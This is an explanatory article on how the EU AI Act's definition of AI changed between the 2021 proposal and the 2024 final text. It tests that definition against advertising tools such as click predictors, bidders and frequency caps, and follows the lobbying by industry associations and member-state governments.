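# IAB Europe and the AI Act's definition of artificial intelligence

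## The 2021 proposal's definition and the advertising software it reached

IAB Europe, founded in 2002 and based in Brussels, is the European trade association for digital advertising. Its members are national associations, such as IAB Spain, IAB Poland and Germany's BVDW, and individual companies in media, technology and marketing. IAB Europe's *About Us* describes its work as representing the industry politically and developing shared standards. Its board includes GroupM, which buys advertising space for brands; Index Exchange, which runs auctions for that space; DoubleVerify, which checks the quality of what brands have bought; and the German publisher Axel Springer, which sells space on its own sites. In a May 2025 report covering 30 markets, IAB Europe put European digital advertising revenue at €118.9 billion, up 16%.

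Online advertising relies heavily on ad tech, the software that buys, sells, targets, delivers and measures ads. Whether EU law should treat ad tech as artificial intelligence became a practical question on 21 April 2021, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal for the AI Act. The answer depended on the proposal's definition of AI, which was broad. Industry groups soon asked for a narrower definition, and the one that became law in 2024 differs a good deal from the original.

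### How the proposal worked

The Commission proposed the Act as a regulation, so it would bind companies in every member state directly, without national legislation. It would also apply to companies outside the EU if they sold an AI system there or if the system's output was used there. An American ad tech firm with French publishers as customers would therefore have to comply. The text distinguished the provider, whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name, from the user, the organisation that puts it to use.

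The proposal based its duties on four levels of risk. The Commission proposed to ban a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and the use of subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. High-risk systems were safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for listed sensitive uses, including biometric identification, education and employment. Their providers would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and put each system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The third level carried only transparency duties, such as making sure people knew that a chatbot was a machine. All other systems carried no new duties, and the National Law Review reported the Commission's view that the vast majority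 of AI systems then in use belonged in this group.

The proposed Act did not apply to software that fell outside its definition of an AI system, however that software was used. Article 3(1), which the Library of Congress (2021) reproduced in its summary of the proposal, set three conditions. The software had to be developed "with one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I", work towards "a given set of human-defined objectives", and be able to "generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing the environments they interact ...".

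The first condition sent the reader to a list at the back. (The final Act also has an Annex I, but that is a different list, of product-safety laws.) In the 2021 version the European Commission sorted techniques into three groups:

- Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following instructions that a person wrote out. The entry named supervised learning (from examples with known answers), unsupervised learning (from data without answers), reinforcement learning (from the results of the software's own actions) and deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks.
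- Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which people write down facts and rules and the software draws conclusions from them. Expert systems and "inference and deductive engines" were among the examples.
- "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods." Bayesian estimation revises an estimate as evidence comes in, while search and optimisation look through possible answers for the best one.

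The last entry has no examples and no limiting words, and much of the trouble over ad tech starts there.

The proposal also let the Commission update the list in Annex I by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the Commission adopts itself and that Parliament or the member states' governments can block but not rewrite. The EU treaties allow this only for the "non-essential" parts of a law. Denmark doubted that the definition of AI was non-essential and asked the Council's lawyers to consider the question. Its comments appear in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper from November of that year. If the definition was essential, any change to the list would have to go through the full legislative process.

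### Five advertising tools under the 2021 wording

Advertising software ranges from large generative models to simple counting programs. The 2021 proposal's definition made it clear whether generative models qualified as AI, but it classified counting programs poorly.

A tool that generates ad text and images would almost certainly have met the proposal's definition. An advertiser types in a description of a product and an audience, and a model trained on large collections of text and pictures returns headlines and images to choose from. The model uses deep learning, which is in the first group of techniques in Annex I. The advertiser's brief supplies the objective, and "content" is the first output that Article 3(1) names.

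A click predictor estimates the chance that a person will click on an ad. A simple version uses logistic regression, a statistical method older than the web. The software gives a weight to each fact about the showing, adds the weights to a starting score to get z, and converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the starting score is −6, showing the ad in the evening adds 0.5, and an earlier visit to the advertiser's shop adds 1.2. Then z is −4.3 and the chance of a click is about 1.3%. The software sets the weights by finding the values that best fit records of who clicked on past ads and who did not.

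The predictor learns from examples with known answers, so it falls under supervised learning. It is also a statistical approach, and its output is a prediction. Annex I listed both techniques, so deleting the statistical entry alone would not have taken the predictor outside the definition.

An automated bidder takes part in real-time bidding, the automated auction for a single ad space that runs while a web page loads. It makes an offer for each space and adjusts later offers based on which earlier ones led to clicks or sales. If the advertiser values a click at 50 cents, the showing in the example above is worth about 0.67 cents, and the bidder has to find how far below that figure it can bid and still win. Annex I covered such software under reinforcement learning or, where the method is simpler, under "search and optimization methods". The second category would have covered even a bidder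 that learned nothing and only calculated the best way to spread a budget over a day. The bidder's output is a decision that influences its environment, since it helps determine which ad the reader sees.

The phrase "human-defined objectives" left open whether the Act would cover software whose objective a computer had defined, a question raised in Verfassungsblog's *Machines Learning the Rule of Law*. Bidding software that learns develops intermediate targets that nobody chose, such as a preference for certain sites at certain hours. But a person set the goal those targets serve, such as the most sales for €10,000, so the software's objective probably counts as human-defined.

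The definition is harder to apply to the campaign report, which gives the advertiser totals and averages: 200,000 showings, 400 clicks, a click rate of 0.2%, €300 spent, 75 cents a click. It contains no forecast and no advice. Yet an average is a statistic, and the Commission set no minimum level of difficulty for "statistical approaches", so on a literal reading the report meets the condition on technique. Whether it meets the condition on output is doubtful. A total is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, though "such as" leaves the list open and one could call a report "content". If "influencing the environments they interact with" qualifies every output, the report probably falls outside the definition, because nothing changes until a person reads it and acts. If the phrase qualifies only "decisions", it does not exclude the report.

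On the better reading, the report falls outside the definition, but a careful lawyer in 2021 could not have promised a client that it did. Denmark read the text more broadly, and complained in its comments that the definition covered "common statistical systems" of a kind that had existed for decades and that nobody should regard as AI.

A frequency cap is a fixed limit on how often one person sees an ad. If the advertiser sets it at three a day, the software counts the showings and withholds the ad after the third. The cap easily meets the definition's output requirement, because withholding the ad is a decision that changes what appears on the page. It is harder to say whether the cap uses a technique listed in Annex I. The annex named expert systems, which consist largely of if-then rules, and the cap is a single if-then rule. The Commission set no minimum number of rules. But the cap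 has no knowledge base and no engine that chains one rule to the next, and most programmers would describe it as a counter and a comparison.

The annex's title, which referred to "artificial intelligence techniques", did not limit the list to the AI kind of logic-based approach. In the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper of Portuguese comments also from November, Portugal pointed out that the proposal defined AI as whatever uses the techniques in the annex. Reading the annex as limited to AI is therefore circular. Portugal concluded that the list admitted "practically all computational techniques and approaches", which would include the frequency cap. Denmark wanted a paragraph in the preamble explaining that codified rules with defined inputs and outputs are not AI, which suggests the Danes thought the existing text might cover such rules.

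Being classed as an AI system would have changed little for most advertising. A bidder or a report used in a shoe campaign would very likely have faced no new duties. The image generator might have brought a duty to disclose if its images could pass for real people or events.

The proposal treated job advertising differently. Its high-risk entry on employment covered systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, "notably for advertising vacancies". A system's intended use was the one its provider described in its instructions and sales materials. A company that sold recruiters a click predictor or a bidder for their campaigns could therefore have had to meet all the duties for high-risk systems. If the same company sold recruiters a product with nothing more sophisticated than a frequency cap, the product would have required a conformity assessment or carried no obligations at all,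 depending on how "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" was read.

### The case for a broad definition

The European Commission's defence of a wide definition starts from the Act's risk levels. Its *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the proposal, argued that the Act reserved its burdens for systems likely to put people's safety or fundamental rights at high risk, and required no more than a little transparency from the rest. On that view, a definition that covers too much does little harm, since an advertiser whose campaign reporting software counts as an AI system has no new duties. Leaving out a harmful system is much worse, because it then escapes both the bans and the high-risk duties, and no later article can bring it back under the Act.

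The case for a broad definition is stronger from the point of view of the people harmed. Suppose an employer's software shows a vacancy only to men under 40, either because a model learned from past hiring that such men click and apply or because somebody wrote the rule by hand. A woman of 50 who never sees the vacancy loses the same opportunity either way. If the law covers only the learned model, the employer's supplier can replace it with a few hand-written rules, accept somewhat worse results, and escape every duty in the Act while the exclusion continues. The best argument for a broad definition is that it covers both methods and so removes the reason to switch.

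Joanna Bryson (2022), professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, argued against a narrow definition in the *Wired* essay *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*. She objected to calls to limit the term to "complex" machine learning, or to reasoning "ordinarily understood" to be intelligent. According to the Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she thought such a limit could lead to a lack of oversight, though she did not want the definition to be too broad either. In *From Definition to Regulation*, Bryson (2025) says she advised on the Act from its earliest stages and calls the finished law "rock-solid".

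Another reason is that the Commission wanted the definition to cover methods nobody had yet developed. In a slide presentation on the website of the IHK, a German chamber of industry and commerce, it said the wording should therefore be "as neutral as possible". It also wanted to cover older symbolic AI, which runs on written rules, and hybrids of old and new. The definition as written would have covered the ad generator, for example, even though few advertisers used such a tool in April 2021. If the Commission had based the definition on the commercial uses common at the time, which were mostly prediction and ranking, it might well have left out "content".

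A wide definition also had a single-market argument in its favour, which companies selling across borders might have liked. The memorandum warned that some member states were already considering national AI rules, and that differing rules would slow trade. Software inside a wide EU definition would face one set of rules, which would often impose no obligations. National parliaments could still make their own rules for software outside it, so a narrow definition could have left ad tech companies with more laws to follow. How far a wide definition would have helped in practice is uncertain, since the Act left data protection and consumer law in place.

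The Commission included a list to provide legal certainty, but its case here is weaker. The idea is reasonable, because people disagree about what intelligence is, whereas a developer knows whether a product uses a neural network or a regression. The list provides that certainty for the generator, the predictor and the bidder, but much less of it for the report and the cap. The proposal's preamble called for a definition clear enough for legal certainty and flexible enough for future technology. Portugal judged the text by that standard and found it "absurdly vague". Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More?* (2021) questioned whether to regulate "an unspecified object" at all.

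The definition's vagueness about the simplest tools does no damage in the case of the shoe campaign, because the proposal attached no duties to the tools used there. But the company that sells to recruiters would need to know before launch whether its simplest product was an AI system, and it could not have found out from Annex I.

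## IAB Europe and the advertising industry's case for a narrower definition

Searches found no IAB Europe paper on the AI Act from 2021 to 2023. One may well exist, since IAB Europe's public list of policy positions has an "Artificial Intelligence" heading with no titles under it, and IAB Europe asks members to log in for the latest positions.

The association's public reviews of those years covered other laws and did not mention the AI Act. IAB Europe (2021) gave most space to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because some members of the European Parliament wanted to use it to ban targeted advertising. The association ran a campaign against the ban, called "No Easy Wins". IAB Europe (2022) added the Data Act and the Media Freedom Act to its list of open files, alongside political advertising and online privacy. Perhaps a ban on targeted ads threatened its members'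 income in a way that the AI Act did not, but that is a guess.

The recorded arguments for a narrower definition come from other associations, and IAB Europe may or may not have shared them.

### The complaint that almost all software was AI

BVDW (2021), IAB Europe's German member association, submitted comments partly with advertising in mind on 6 August, the last day of the Commission's consultation. It objected that the proposal's Annex I would cover almost every software application, including anything that used statistics. BVDW thought the danger typical of AI came mainly from self-learning systems, and it wanted the law to cover only AI in a narrower sense. It also asked for a definition based on features a system must have, because it expected a broad definition with exceptions to leave companies unsure of their legal position.

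BVDW overstated the reach of the text. The campaign report, for example, probably did not meet the condition on output. But a company that faces fines needs more certainty than that, so the complaint was fair on that point.

DIGITALEUROPE (2021), which represents technology companies, called the definition "too wide" and described the statistical and optimisation methods in Annex I as rather "basic" algorithms. Its main worry was that companies would have to check whether the definition covered software that nobody normally calls AI. AIM (2022), the European Brands Association, whose members buy advertising, also feared legal uncertainty and, eventually, over-regulation.

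In the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), seven national AI associations agreed that almost any existing or future software could count as AI, and wanted the definition limited to "real AI applications". But they also wanted the bans and duties to cover "measures having equivalent effect", because a company could otherwise carry out a prohibited or high-risk use with technology outside the definition. Supporters of a broad definition worried about the same loophole.

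The Forum's proposal would close the loophole, but it would also burden the Forum's own members. A firm using hand-written rules would have to work out whether those rules had an effect equivalent to an AI system's, which is harder than looking up a technique in an annex. The Forum's German member, KI Bundesverband (2024), still criticised the definition in January 2024, though by then it asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage.

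### Where to draw a narrower line

Agreeing that Annex I was too long is easier than deciding what should have replaced it. The associations' suggested replacements would have classified advertising software quite differently.

DIGITALEUROPE suggested covering only techniques that might pose a high risk because of "their evolving nature or other aspects of their functioning". This is similar to BVDW's emphasis on self-learning. Either test would cover a bidding system that adjusts its offers after each auction, but would very likely exclude the campaign report and the frequency cap.

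The click predictor is harder to classify because a company can freeze its learned weights and use them unchanged for six months. If "evolving" means that the software changes while in use, switching off the updates would take the predictor outside the definition, even if it had learned to show a job vacancy mainly to young men and continued to do so.

DOT Europe (2021) represented 21 internet companies, including Google, Facebook and Amazon, all large sellers of advertising. It wanted the definition to exclude "purely statistical or linear programming systems". Linear programming finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum within fixed limits. Suppose an advertiser has €1,000 a day to spend on two sites. The first returns 2 clicks per euro but has room for only €600 of ads, and the second returns 1.5 clicks per euro. If a and b are the amounts spent on each, the software maximises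 2a + 1.5b, subject to a + b ≤ 1,000 and a ≤ 600, with neither amount below zero. It allocates €600 to the first site and €400 to the second, for 1,800 clicks.

Excluding that calculation seems reasonable, since few people would call it intelligent. But if the figures 2 and 1.5 come from a model trained on past clicks, part of the system has learned from data, and someone must decide whether the whole system is still "purely" linear programming.

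DOT Europe's exclusion for statistical systems would have mattered more. Deleting the statistical entry from Annex I would have left the click predictor within the definition, but an express exclusion for purely statistical systems might have removed it, and with it a common way of deciding who sees an ad. That would have been a much larger concession than excluding spreadsheets and averages.

BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* recommended the definition written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the Commission. BusinessEurope wanted to focus on systems that display intelligent behaviour and act with some degree of autonomy. The bidder fits this description well because it makes offers without human approval. The predictor only returns a number and the ad generator only drafts, so whether they fit would depend on whether producing an output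 counts as taking an action. The frequency cap does act on its own when it withholds an ad, so only the word "intelligent" would exclude it, and people disagree about what that word means.

BusinessEurope and 13 other associations returned to the definition of AI in the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, addressed to the European Parliament while it was preparing its position. IAB Europe did not sign. The signatories asked for a definition that industry recognised, that followed the work of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and that did not include "non-AI tools". The dispute was over which tools counted as AI, since nobody was proposing to regulate tools they regarded as non-AI.

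### Testing the cost argument

The Federation of European Data and Marketing (FEDMA) made the cost argument most directly. Its 2023 document *AI Act* set the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's texts side by side for the final negotiations and asked readers which they supported. FEDMA recommended against a broad definition because it could cover many software applications and lead to "retroactive" costs, the expense of making systems already on the market comply with the new law.

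This argument has some merit, because a marketing company may depend on a model trained years ago on data nobody kept, and documenting it properly could mean rebuilding it. Article 83 of the 2021 proposal would generally have exempted high-risk systems already on the market unless their design or intended purpose later changed significantly. But companies revise advertising software often, so the exemption might not have lasted long.

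Most advertising software had very little to comply with, which weakens FEDMA's argument. FEDMA itself pointed out that advertising job vacancies was the only marketing use on all three institutions' high-risk lists. BVDW wrote that the Commission had rightly treated digital marketing as low-risk.

This also weakens DIGITALEUROPE's point about the burden of checking. A company can look at what its product does before considering the definition. If the product sells shoes, does not converse with people or produce realistic fakes, and is clearly outside the banned practices, the company has no practical need to know whether it is legally AI. The law firm Linklaters reached much the same conclusion about the final Act in *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”*, calling the question "largely academic" outside the regulated uses.

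Large estimates of the Act's total cost do not strengthen the argument because, even if accurate, they do not show what it would cost a shoe retailer to keep its bidding software. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) reported one such estimate, a forecast of €31 billion for the European economy from the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, and advised readers to look at who sat on such organisations' boards.

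The real costs were in recruitment. BVDW feared that the employment entry might cover job advertising campaigns, which would have considerable consequences for German advertisers and publishers in that business. DIGITALEUROPE added that the expense would recur, because providers of high-risk systems would have to monitor and report on them and repeat the conformity assessment after any substantial modification.

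Even there, a narrower definition would not have reliably solved the problem. It would have exempted a supplier whose product used nothing more sophisticated than a frequency cap. But nearly every version the associations proposed would still have covered a supplier of bidding systems that use machine learning, which would have had to pay for the same assessment.

Changing the high-risk rules was a better way to cut those costs, and FEDMA's comparison shows that both Parliament and the Council proposed changes. Each replaced "advertising vacancies" with wording about targeted job advertisements. The Council also exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. Parliament wanted to limit the high-risk category to systems that posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system did not pose such a risk could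 notify the authorities, who would have three months to object.

In its principles, BVDW argued under the slogan of regulating effects instead of technology that the risks of AI come from how and where people use it. That is hard to reconcile with its wish for a definition centred on self-learning systems, because if the use creates the risk, there is no obvious reason for the law to treat a hand-written rule differently from a learned one.

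### What else depended on being an AI system

The cost argument looks stronger if the number of duties might increase. The proposal let the Commission add uses to the high-risk list, and BVDW complained that it was unclear how this would work. DIGITALEUROPE wanted evidence for each addition, early consultation and a long transition period. However, the Commission could add uses only within the eight areas already listed, such as employment and law enforcement, and these did not include ordinary consumer advertising.

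Parliament and the Council faced no such limit while they were writing the law, and advertisers had reason to watch them. The Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 27 June 2022* reports that members discussed proposals to restrict targeted advertising through the AI Act as well as the Digital Services Act. Its *AIG Newsletter 25 July 2022* reports a discussion of AI Act amendments that the group saw as restricting the use of personal data for online ads. The German consumer federation vzbv had already argued in *KI-Regeln für Fairness und Verbrauchervertrauen* (2021) that the Act's scope was too narrow and should be widened, citing hidden discrimination among its concerns.

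Parliament's 2023 text gave the worry some basis. FEDMA recorded two additions to the high-risk list that were close to advertising. One covered systems intended to influence how people vote, but not tools that only helped organise a campaign behind the scenes. The other covered the software that very large social media platforms use to recommend their users' posts. An ad tech company with political clients could reasonably have read the first as a warning. If it had accepted a broad definition in 2021 because the duties were few, it could have faced new ones two years later.

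Even so, a narrower definition would have exempted mainly the simplest tools. Bidding systems that use machine learning would still have counted as AI, so a company selling them to political parties would have done better to contest the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The bans raised a different problem because they applied to every AI system, whether or not it was on the high-risk list. The 2021 proposal banned harmful subliminal manipulation, and Parliament wanted to ban "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well. FEDMA asked for wording that could not be read as covering legitimate marketing. Parliament partly granted this request with a passage in the preamble stating that lawful commercial practices, for example in advertising, should not in themselves count as violations.

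The ban was also not entirely new for subliminal advertising. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that EU audiovisual law already prohibited subliminal techniques in commercial communications. Hardly anyone wanted a definition that excluded the tools best suited to manipulating people, such as a generator that writes a different message for each reader.

BVDW's most specific advertising example concerned transparency. It feared that Article 52 of the proposal would force publishers to tell readers in advance when software analyses a web page or app to place an ad matching its subject, such as an ad for shoes with an article about running. The example is weak because the provisions BVDW quoted covered emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and systems intended to interact with people, whereas this software classifies pages. BVDW itself thought such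 a duty lay outside the article's purpose.

The definition also affected which national laws could remain in force alongside the Act. When an EU law imposes maximum harmonisation, member states may not set weaker or stricter rules on the matters it covers. In its response to the proposal, the University of Aberdeen warned that if the Act worked this way for every AI system within its scope, governments might be unable to regulate low-risk systems beyond the Act's very light rules. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the same concern in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

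A broad definition of AI could make stricter national rules harder to defend, so on this point the people who wanted those rules had the most to lose from it. Suppose a member state wanted every company that uses AI to bid for ads to keep a public record of why each person was shown each ad. If the bidding software was an AI system under the Act, its provider could argue that the EU had already decided what providers of such systems had to do for the public, which was almost nothing. That argument would be much weaker if the software fell outside the definition.

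How far the Act would have displaced national law was uncertain. The Council's text, which FEDMA reproduced, preserved some national laws, such as those on labour and the protection of minors, that limited the use of AI systems while pursuing other legitimate aims. These laws could not be specific to AI. A general ban on showing gambling ads to children would probably have survived, but a record-keeping rule written only for AI bidders would have been much easier to challenge.

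## How Council, Parliament and the final text changed the definition

The associations' main complaint, that almost any software could count as AI, soon had support among member states' governments. In November 2021 the Council of the European Union, where these governments negotiate EU laws, compiled written comments from 17 of them. At least ten thought the definition too broad or wanted it narrower.

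### What the governments asked for

Austria wrote that the annex would class almost any modern software as AI. Estonia wanted to cover only the more complicated uses of machine learning and deep learning. Slovakia doubted that any real AI system used only the statistical and optimisation methods in the annex, and asked for an example.

Poland and the Czech Republic went furthest in trying to exclude statistical methods. Poland proposed excluding "statistical techniques and regressive logic". The Czech Republic considered statistical prediction methods such as linear and "logical" (presumably logistic) regression less risky than autonomous systems based on machine learning, and its proposal to leave them out would have exempted the simple click predictor.

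Denmark proposed requiring "a level of autonomy", meaning that the system itself finds and chooses suitable steps towards an objective that people have set. Portugal, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria preferred the High-Level Expert Group's definition, as did BusinessEurope.

Spain wanted the definition to exclude ordinary software. It also suggested widening the definition by replacing "software" with "machine-based system", so that the Act would cover future hardware such as neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain.

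Several governments worried about software they used themselves. Sweden feared that the high-risk rules would seriously affect police work if they covered simple systems with fixed, human-written algorithms. Belgium mentioned police search engines and the work of its immigration office. It added that randomised medical trials were "statistical approaches" too, though few people would call them AI. Finland said that its public sector already used rule-based methods, and it did not want unnecessary burdens on that sector.

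### The Council's text of December 2022

The member states take turns chairing the Council's negotiations for six months each. Slovenia drafted a first partial compromise, and France produced a complete one in June 2022. The Czech Republic wrote the version that the Council adopted on 6 December 2022 as its general approach, which was its position for negotiations with Parliament. StandICT.eu, a European project on technical standards, described two options for narrowing the definition, either to machine learning alone or to machine learning and knowledge-based systems.

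The Council of the EU kept knowledge-based systems in the definition. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), it said it wanted to distinguish AI from "more classical software systems". An AI system now had to infer how to achieve objectives that people had given it, using machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both. It also needed "elements" of autonomy. The Council had replaced "a certain level" with "elements" to make the text clearer and more precise, but the new word does not seem clearer.

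The Council's text removed the 2021 Annex I and the Commission's power to change its list by delegated act. Denmark and Slovakia had questioned that power, and the Netherlands had asked for member states to have more say. The Commission could still specify and update techniques within the two remaining groups, but only by implementing act, a procedure in which committees of national officials supervise the Commission.

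Deleting the statistical group had a limited effect. The Council added a recital, a numbered paragraph of the preamble, that described learning as "optimizing from data the parameters of the model" and listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods under machine learning. The click predictor therefore remained an AI system in a text drafted by the Czech presidency, although a year earlier the Czech government had wanted regression left out.

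The Council's text excluded statistics that involve no learning or reasoning, such as the totals in a campaign report. Printing an average is also excluded, because it doesn't involve inferring how to achieve anything. This holds even though an average could be considered a fitted parameter, since it is the number with the smallest total squared distance from the data.

The Council also granted Denmark's request to exclude codified rules. The preamble to its draft excluded systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". No other draft excluded the frequency cap as clearly.

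The autonomy requirement was much weaker than the one Denmark had in mind, because the Council measured autonomy by how far a system functions without human involvement. A frequency cap that withholds ads overnight with no one involved is highly autonomous in that sense, even though it does not determine how to pursue its objective.

### Parliament's text of June 2023

Parliament based its definition on the OECD's. Akin's *EU negotiators agreed on a definition of AI* (2023), an American law firm's update, dates the agreement to 7 March. The agreed text replaced "software" with "a machine-based system", allowed objectives to be "explicit or implicit", and required the system to be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It named no techniques and, unlike the Council's, did not require the system to infer anything.

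The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the vote. The Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 26 June 2023* (2023) said that MEPs had followed the OECD to encourage a standard definition that other countries would recognise, which is a different aim from reducing the number of products the law covers.

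In the preamble to its amendments, the European Parliament (2023) distinguished AI from "simpler software systems or programming approaches". But it warned that comparatively simple techniques could leave legal gaps that the Act needed to address, especially when combined with machine learning. Its examples were knowledge-based approaches, Bayesian estimation and decision trees (which sort cases through a series of questions).

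Parliament's text was probably broader than the Commission's on one point, because its preamble explained that an output influences its environment "even by merely introducing new information to it". The advertiser would have lost the best argument for excluding the campaign report and would have had to rely on the general remark about simpler software.

### Does following the OECD make the definition narrower?

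The 14 associations behind the joint industry statement had asked Parliament for a definition that followed the OECD's work and left out "non-AI tools". Following the OECD's wording would not automatically exclude those tools. OECD member countries also approved a revised definition in November 2023, during the negotiations, and the OECD published the old and new wording with its reasons for the change.

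| | 2021 proposal | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | software | machine-based system | machine-based system |
| Technique | at least one from Annex I | none named | none named |
| Objectives | human-defined | human-defined | explicit or implicit |
| What it does | generates outputs | makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | infers from its input how to generate outputs |
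| Outputs | content, predictions, recommendations and decisions, as examples | predictions, recommendations and decisions only | predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, as examples |
| Effect | influencing the environments it interacts with | influencing real or virtual environments | can influence physical or virtual environments |
| Autonomy | not mentioned | varying levels | varying levels, also of adaptiveness after deployment |

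The 2019 OECD definition is clearer than the 2021 proposal about the two simplest advertising tools. It excludes the campaign report, because its list of outputs is closed and a total is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. It includes the frequency cap, which runs on a machine, serves an objective that a person set, and decides whether an ad appears on a page. The main doubt about the cap in 2021 concerned its technique, which the OECD definition does not mention. The cap's autonomy might be disputed, but it acts without anyone's approval.

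Dropping the list of techniques could have widened the Act, because even a long list excludes any technique not on it. Without a list, the definition would rely on its other conditions, and the 2019 text had few that would exclude a simple program.

Most of the 2023 changes either widened the OECD's definition or didn't affect its scope. Humans no longer had to define the objectives, and the list of outputs became open-ended. Adding "content" to that list probably didn't affect the scope, since the OECD regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It added the word to make clear that generative AI was included. AI systems vary in adaptiveness, so a system that never changes after launch can still qualify.

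The main new limit is the word "infers", which the OECD interprets broadly. In its interpretation, a system infers how to generate outputs when it computes an output by passing input "through one or more models and underlying algorithms". People may provide that input, which can include rules as well as data. The OECD also gives a set of human-specified rules as one way for a system to have implicit objectives, so its interpretation gives a company little basis for excluding rule-based software.

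The EU and the OECD also influenced each other. Parliament's negotiators had agreed on "explicit or implicit" objectives and "physical or virtual environments" eight months before the OECD published those words. The OECD said that it wanted its definition to align with work under way in the EU and Japan, and that replacing "real" with "physical" matched other international processes. By late 2023, the OECD definition that the EU was being asked to follow had been revised partly with the EU in mind.

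### The final wording

When the trilogue, the negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, reached the definition in July 2023, the institutions still disagreed on it. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* reports that Spain, then chairing the Council, gave the other governments the options of moving towards Parliament's text, keeping their own, or waiting for the OECD.

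The final definition mostly follows the OECD's revised text. Article 3(1), as Springlex (2024) reproduces it, covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" for explicit or implicit objectives. It gives the OECD's four examples of outputs, which need only be able to influence physical or virtual environments. The system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

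The word "may" makes adaptation after deployment optional, so a click predictor with frozen weights can still meet the definition. This matters to companies that had wanted a test based on self-learning.

Recital 12 makes this definition narrower than the OECD's. According to the recital in the text the Council of the European Union issued in May 2024, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", a threshold that the OECD's explanation does not contain. Inference in the recital includes obtaining outputs, which nearly every program does, and being able to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. The second element is a reason to exclude a program that only adds up clicks.

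The recital also keeps the Council's two groups of techniques, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Council's 2022 definition required a system to use at least one of them. The final text is wider on this point, because the recital says only that the techniques enabling inference "include" them. A system that uses a new method outside both groups could therefore still count as AI.

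The exclusion of human-written rules remained almost unchanged in the final text. The definition "should not cover" systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Parliament's preamble had no such sentence, so the exclusion came from the Council's side of the negotiation. This wording would exclude the frequency cap, which the OECD's 2019 wording would probably have included.

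The exclusion is harder to apply to software that derives new rules from existing ones. Suppose a publisher's staff enter one rule that betting ads are adult ads and another that adult ads may not appear beside children's programmes. From these, the software derives a third rule that nobody wrote down, that betting ads may not appear beside children's programmes. Recital 12 treats systems that "infer from encoded knowledge" as AI. But people defined both original rules, and the third follows from them automatically, so a supplier could argue that the exclusion applies.

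The supplier's reading is probably too generous. People usually write the rules in a knowledge-based system, so if human authorship were enough to exclude it, the recital's reference to knowledge-based approaches would cover very little. It makes more sense to exclude software that only carries out its rules and include software that reasons from them. But the difference can be small, and the exclusion appears only in the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, so a company relying on the exclusion also has to show that its product does not "infer" under Article 3(1).

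The final definition is narrower than the 2021 proposal for the simplest programs and somewhat wider elsewhere. It covers systems that are more than software, systems with unstated objectives, and systems that use unlisted techniques. The ad generator, the click predictor and the learning bidder were AI systems under the Commission's wording, and none of these changes clearly excludes them.

### Who brought the changes about

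Industry got several changes it had asked for. Lawmakers removed the group of statistical approaches, added a reference to autonomy, and followed the OECD's wording in the final text. Before the general approach was adopted, BusinessEurope called the Council's work on the definition "highly positive" and praised the reference to autonomy in particular. This shows that the result suited its members, but does not establish that they caused it.

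Lobbying may well have played a part. BVDW sent its comments in August 2021, more than two months before the governments' deadline of 26 October, so officials had time to read industry's objections before writing their own. The Czech Republic and Sweden used almost the same words about "simple" systems with unchanging algorithms determined by humans, which suggests that they shared a draft or a source. But that source could as easily have been another government or a police authority as a trade association, since Sweden made the point about law enforcement.

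The governments also had their own reasons to want the same changes, because a broad definition might cover software used by their police forces and immigration offices. Denmark's comments are the closest documented precedent for excluding human-written rules, and several governments shared Denmark's objection to letting the Commission rewrite the list.

In 2021, Spain asked for "machine-based" and "varying degrees of autonomy", and the Act ended up with nearly the same words. Spain also chaired the Council's side of the trilogue in the second half of 2023. The similarity alone doesn't show that Spain was the source, because both ideas were in the OECD's 2019 definition and Parliament had adopted them before Spain took the chair.

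Industry associations also failed to get some of the limits they wanted. The Council's text left out DOT Europe's exclusion for purely statistical systems and expressly included logistic regression. Associations had also pushed for a self-learning requirement, which the final Act does not contain. The Polish and Czech governments likewise failed to secure their exclusions for statistics.

There is no recorded request from IAB Europe to compare with the final definition. The Advertising Information Group's newsletter lists an IAB Europe event on using AI in marketing, planned for two weeks after Parliament's vote. The event shows that IAB Europe was interested in the technology, but not what it thought of the definition.

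## Which advertising software the final definition covers

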